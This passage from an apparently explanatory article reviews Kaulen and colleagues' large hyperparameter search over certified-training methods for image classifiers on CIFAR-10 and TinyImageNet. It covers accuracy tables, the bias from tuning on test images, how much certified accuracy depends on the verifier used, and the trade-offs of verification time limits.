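| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 457 | 8 | 202 |
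| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 297 | 12 | 518 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 340 | 12 | 391 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 | 9 | 408 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 1,568 | 5 | 210 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1,495 | 7 | 888 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,577 | 2 | 208 |

The times in the table add up to about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single card, split almost evenly between search and verification. A search for MTL-IBP took 2.1 to 2.5 times as long as one for IBP, close to the ratio of single training runs in CTBENCH. At 2/255, verification takes much longer than training. Complete verification of one network took more than five days, while one MTL-IBP trial took about 47 minutes if the 237 hours cover all 300 trials.

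### What better tuning changed

For each CTBENCH result, Kaulen and colleagues picked a comparable network from their own front. The table gives each picked network's accuracies in percent and their change from CTBENCH in percentage points.

| Setting | Method | Natural | Change | Certified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 69.18 | +1.69 | 55.99 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | +8.73 | 60.94 | +3.83 |
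| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 80.15 | +2.29 | 64.44 | +0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87 | +1.05 | 64.54 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98 | +2.47 | 35.35 | +0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.47 | +4.22 | 34.41 | +1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06 | +3.35 | 34.26 | −1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18 | −0.10 | 35.27 | −0.14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.12 | +5.35 | 21.60 | +1.78 |
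| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 30.82 | +2.38 | 22.20 | +0.06 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10 | +11.52 | 27.42 | +6.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | +3.78 | 30.67 | +2.94 |

Earlier work had undertuned IBP and CROWN-IBP, mainly by giving the clean-image loss too little weight. In the tuned IBP networks at 8/255, this loss keeps roughly half or more of the total weight after the ramp-up, while CTBENCH's grid allowed at most 30%. Part of CROWN-IBP's improvement on CIFAR-10 came from switching off loss fusion, which Kaulen and colleagues did because the results were better without it. This also helps explain why CROWN-IBP's searches took the longest on CIFAR-10.

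At 2/255, the joint front of all four methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR leads on natural accuracy. One of its networks reaches 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, beating the MTL-IBP network with the highest natural accuracy (81.54% and 62.82%) on both measures. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but by only 0.12 points (64.61% against 64.49%). Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because retraining with other seeds can produce them.

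The same division is clearer on TinyImageNet, where SABR reaches up to 42.27% natural accuracy and MTL-IBP up to 30.67% certified accuracy. These results are 2.2 and 2.9 points higher, respectively, than the best earlier MTL-IBP values for the same measures. The tuned MTL-IBP network also has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than the published AD-CERT network, with nearly the same natural accuracy, and was trained without a teacher. AD-CERT and CC-DIST have not had a comparable search, so they may improve with one too.

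At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the networks with the highest natural accuracy, up to 62.20% with 28.33% certified accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is higher. The differences are modest across the front. The comparison may slightly understate SABR's certified accuracy, because the search capped λ at 0.5 and both earlier studies chose 0.7 at this radius.

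### What the attack still adds

These results weaken the case for attacks at 8/255 but not at small radii. At 2/255, tuned MTL-IBP beats tuned IBP by 10.7 points in natural accuracy and 8.6 points in certified accuracy, almost the same lead as in CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, it leads by 7.6 and 9.1 points, respectively. At 8/255, where the two methods have equal certified accuracy, MTL-IBP's lead in natural accuracy shrinks from 5.8 to 3.2 points. Giving the clean-image loss more weight can provide much of that gain in natural accuracy without an attack.

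Tuning changes the comparison with tighter bounds more. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by 11.2 points in natural accuracy and 7.3 points in certified accuracy. After tuning, both leads are about 3.5 points. The attack is still the better use of compute, since tuning CROWN-IBP took a third longer than tuning MTL-IBP.

The study provides less evidence about how strong the attack should be. The best MTL-IBP networks on TinyImageNet use seven attack steps, whereas De Palma and colleagues and Mao and colleagues used one. The six additional steps add 6T to every training step. The search selected for accuracy alone, so it would not have favored a single step that did almost as well. The new configurations also have a larger training radius, a larger attack radius and a smaller α, so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra steps.

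Some users may also not need a full search. As a baseline, Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varied only α, over 20 values. Measured with CROWN, the resulting front was competitive with the 300-trial search's front at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255. This shortcut works only if someone has already found good values for the other settings.

### Tuning on the test set

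Many researchers in this field, including De Palma and colleagues, tune on the test images. Picking the best of many configurations this way favours those that do well by luck. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and evaluated the chosen networks on the test set.

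At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on the held-out images for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. If the held-out images were also excluded from training, the smaller training set would explain part of the difference. The difference is still in the direction one would expect from tuning on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new images.

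Nearly all published results share this bias, so it does not necessarily change the order of the methods, but it favours whichever method had more trials. Extensive tuning can put a new method a fraction of a point ahead of figures copied from older papers without any real improvement. The gains over older results in the table above call for the same caution, because 300 trials offer more chances for a lucky result than a brief manual search. A lead of less than one point in certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless both methods had equal tuning and several seeds. The leads of hybrid methods over IBP at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are too large for selection to explain.

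Random seeds cause a similar problem. Each trial trained one network, and when Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen 2/255 configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures.

### Certified accuracy depends on the verifier

Mao and colleagues checked their 2/255 networks with three verifiers of increasing precision. All figures are certified accuracies in percent.

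| Training method | Plain intervals | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order under plain intervals as under branch and bound, which is a complete verifier. MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points with branch and bound but trails it by 31 points with CROWN-IBP and 54 points with intervals. Its gain at this radius is therefore available only to users with enough compute to run branch and bound.

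The choice between complete verifiers matters far less. Mao and colleagues ran two, MN-BaB and OVAL, on the same CIFAR-10 networks. At 2/255, both verifiers certified the same 6,436 images and disagreed on 15 others. At 8/255, they disagreed on nine. If two papers use different complete verifiers with similar time limits, the choice of verifier is unlikely to explain a gap of a full percentage point in certified accuracy.

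### Certification times and timeouts

The table lists certification and training times in seconds for one network and the full test set. The AD-CERT times come from different hardware and a different verifier.

| Method | 2/255: training | 2/255: certification | 8/255: training | 8/255: certification | TinyImageNet: training | TinyImageNet: certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 12,000 | 130,000 | 11,000 | 19,000 | 67,000 | 4,900 |
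| SABR | 24,000 | 160,000 | 41,000 | 65,000 | 110,000 | 18,000 |
| MTL-IBP | 36,000 | 270,000 | 22,000 | 56,000 | 150,000 | 5,100 |
| AD-CERT | 26,600 | 261,000 | 15,900 | 35,800 | 89,700 | 154,000 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, certifying the MTL-IBP network took 7.5 times as long as training it. The network took 24,000 seconds longer to train than the IBP network and 140,000 seconds longer to certify, so the attack accounts for the smaller part of the extra time needed for the accuracy gain at this radius.

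CTBENCH's certification time for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, 5,100 seconds, looks too low. The verifier left 76 images undecided, which would take 76,000 seconds if each ran to the 1,000-second time limit. Kaulen and colleagues needed about 374,000 seconds for each of their MTL-IBP networks on this dataset. Perhaps many of the CTBENCH runs stopped before the time limit.

Most of the verification time goes to a small share of the images. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image at 2/255, total verification time fell by more than five sixths, from 1,311 to 208 hours for the ten MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. For MTL-IBP, that saves about 397,000 seconds per network. The lower limit saves at most 900 seconds per image, so on average at least 441 of the 10,000 images must have run past 100 seconds.

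The shorter limit lowered certified accuracy somewhat but left the front nearly unchanged, with most of the same configurations on it. A similar result on TinyImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds, which cut verification time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR. The paper describes the saving on CIFAR-10 as more than tenfold, but its totals give factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

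Running fewer trials does more harm than lowering the verification time limit. Fifty trials per seed usually came close to the final front, but between 50 and 100 trials the area under SABR's front on TinyImageNet grew by 9%, compared with 1.5% for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise anyone short of compute to reduce the time limit first and the number of trials second. With a limit of 100 seconds, the full MTL-IBP study at 2/255 would take about 445 hours instead of 1,550.

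### The case for cheap verification

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should design training methods that make networks faster to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Long limits restrict the research to groups with large computing clusters, and short limits are enough to tell methods apart. Fast verification also matters in practice because a certificate covers only one image, so a system that needs guarantees for new images has to run the verifier on each of them. Interval bounds take about as much time as two forward passes, while branch and bound may run for 15 minutes and fail.

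The certified accuracy lost by replacing branch and bound with simpler bounds depends on the radius. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 8/255, switching to plain intervals loses less than one point. Switching to linear bounds loses 2.4 points on TinyImageNet and 11.9 points at 2/255.

These losses are probably larger than necessary, since De Palma and colleagues chose α for verification with branch and bound, and a larger α would suit a verifier that uses less compute. Even without retuning, the 2/255 network compares reasonably well with networks that are easy to verify. Among the CTBENCH networks, the one trained with CROWN-IBP has the highest certified accuracy under linear bounds that take little compute, at 54.86%, but its natural accuracy is only 67.60%. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 3.5 points lower and its natural accuracy 12.5 points higher, although its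 linear bounds come from a somewhat more precise and slower verifier.
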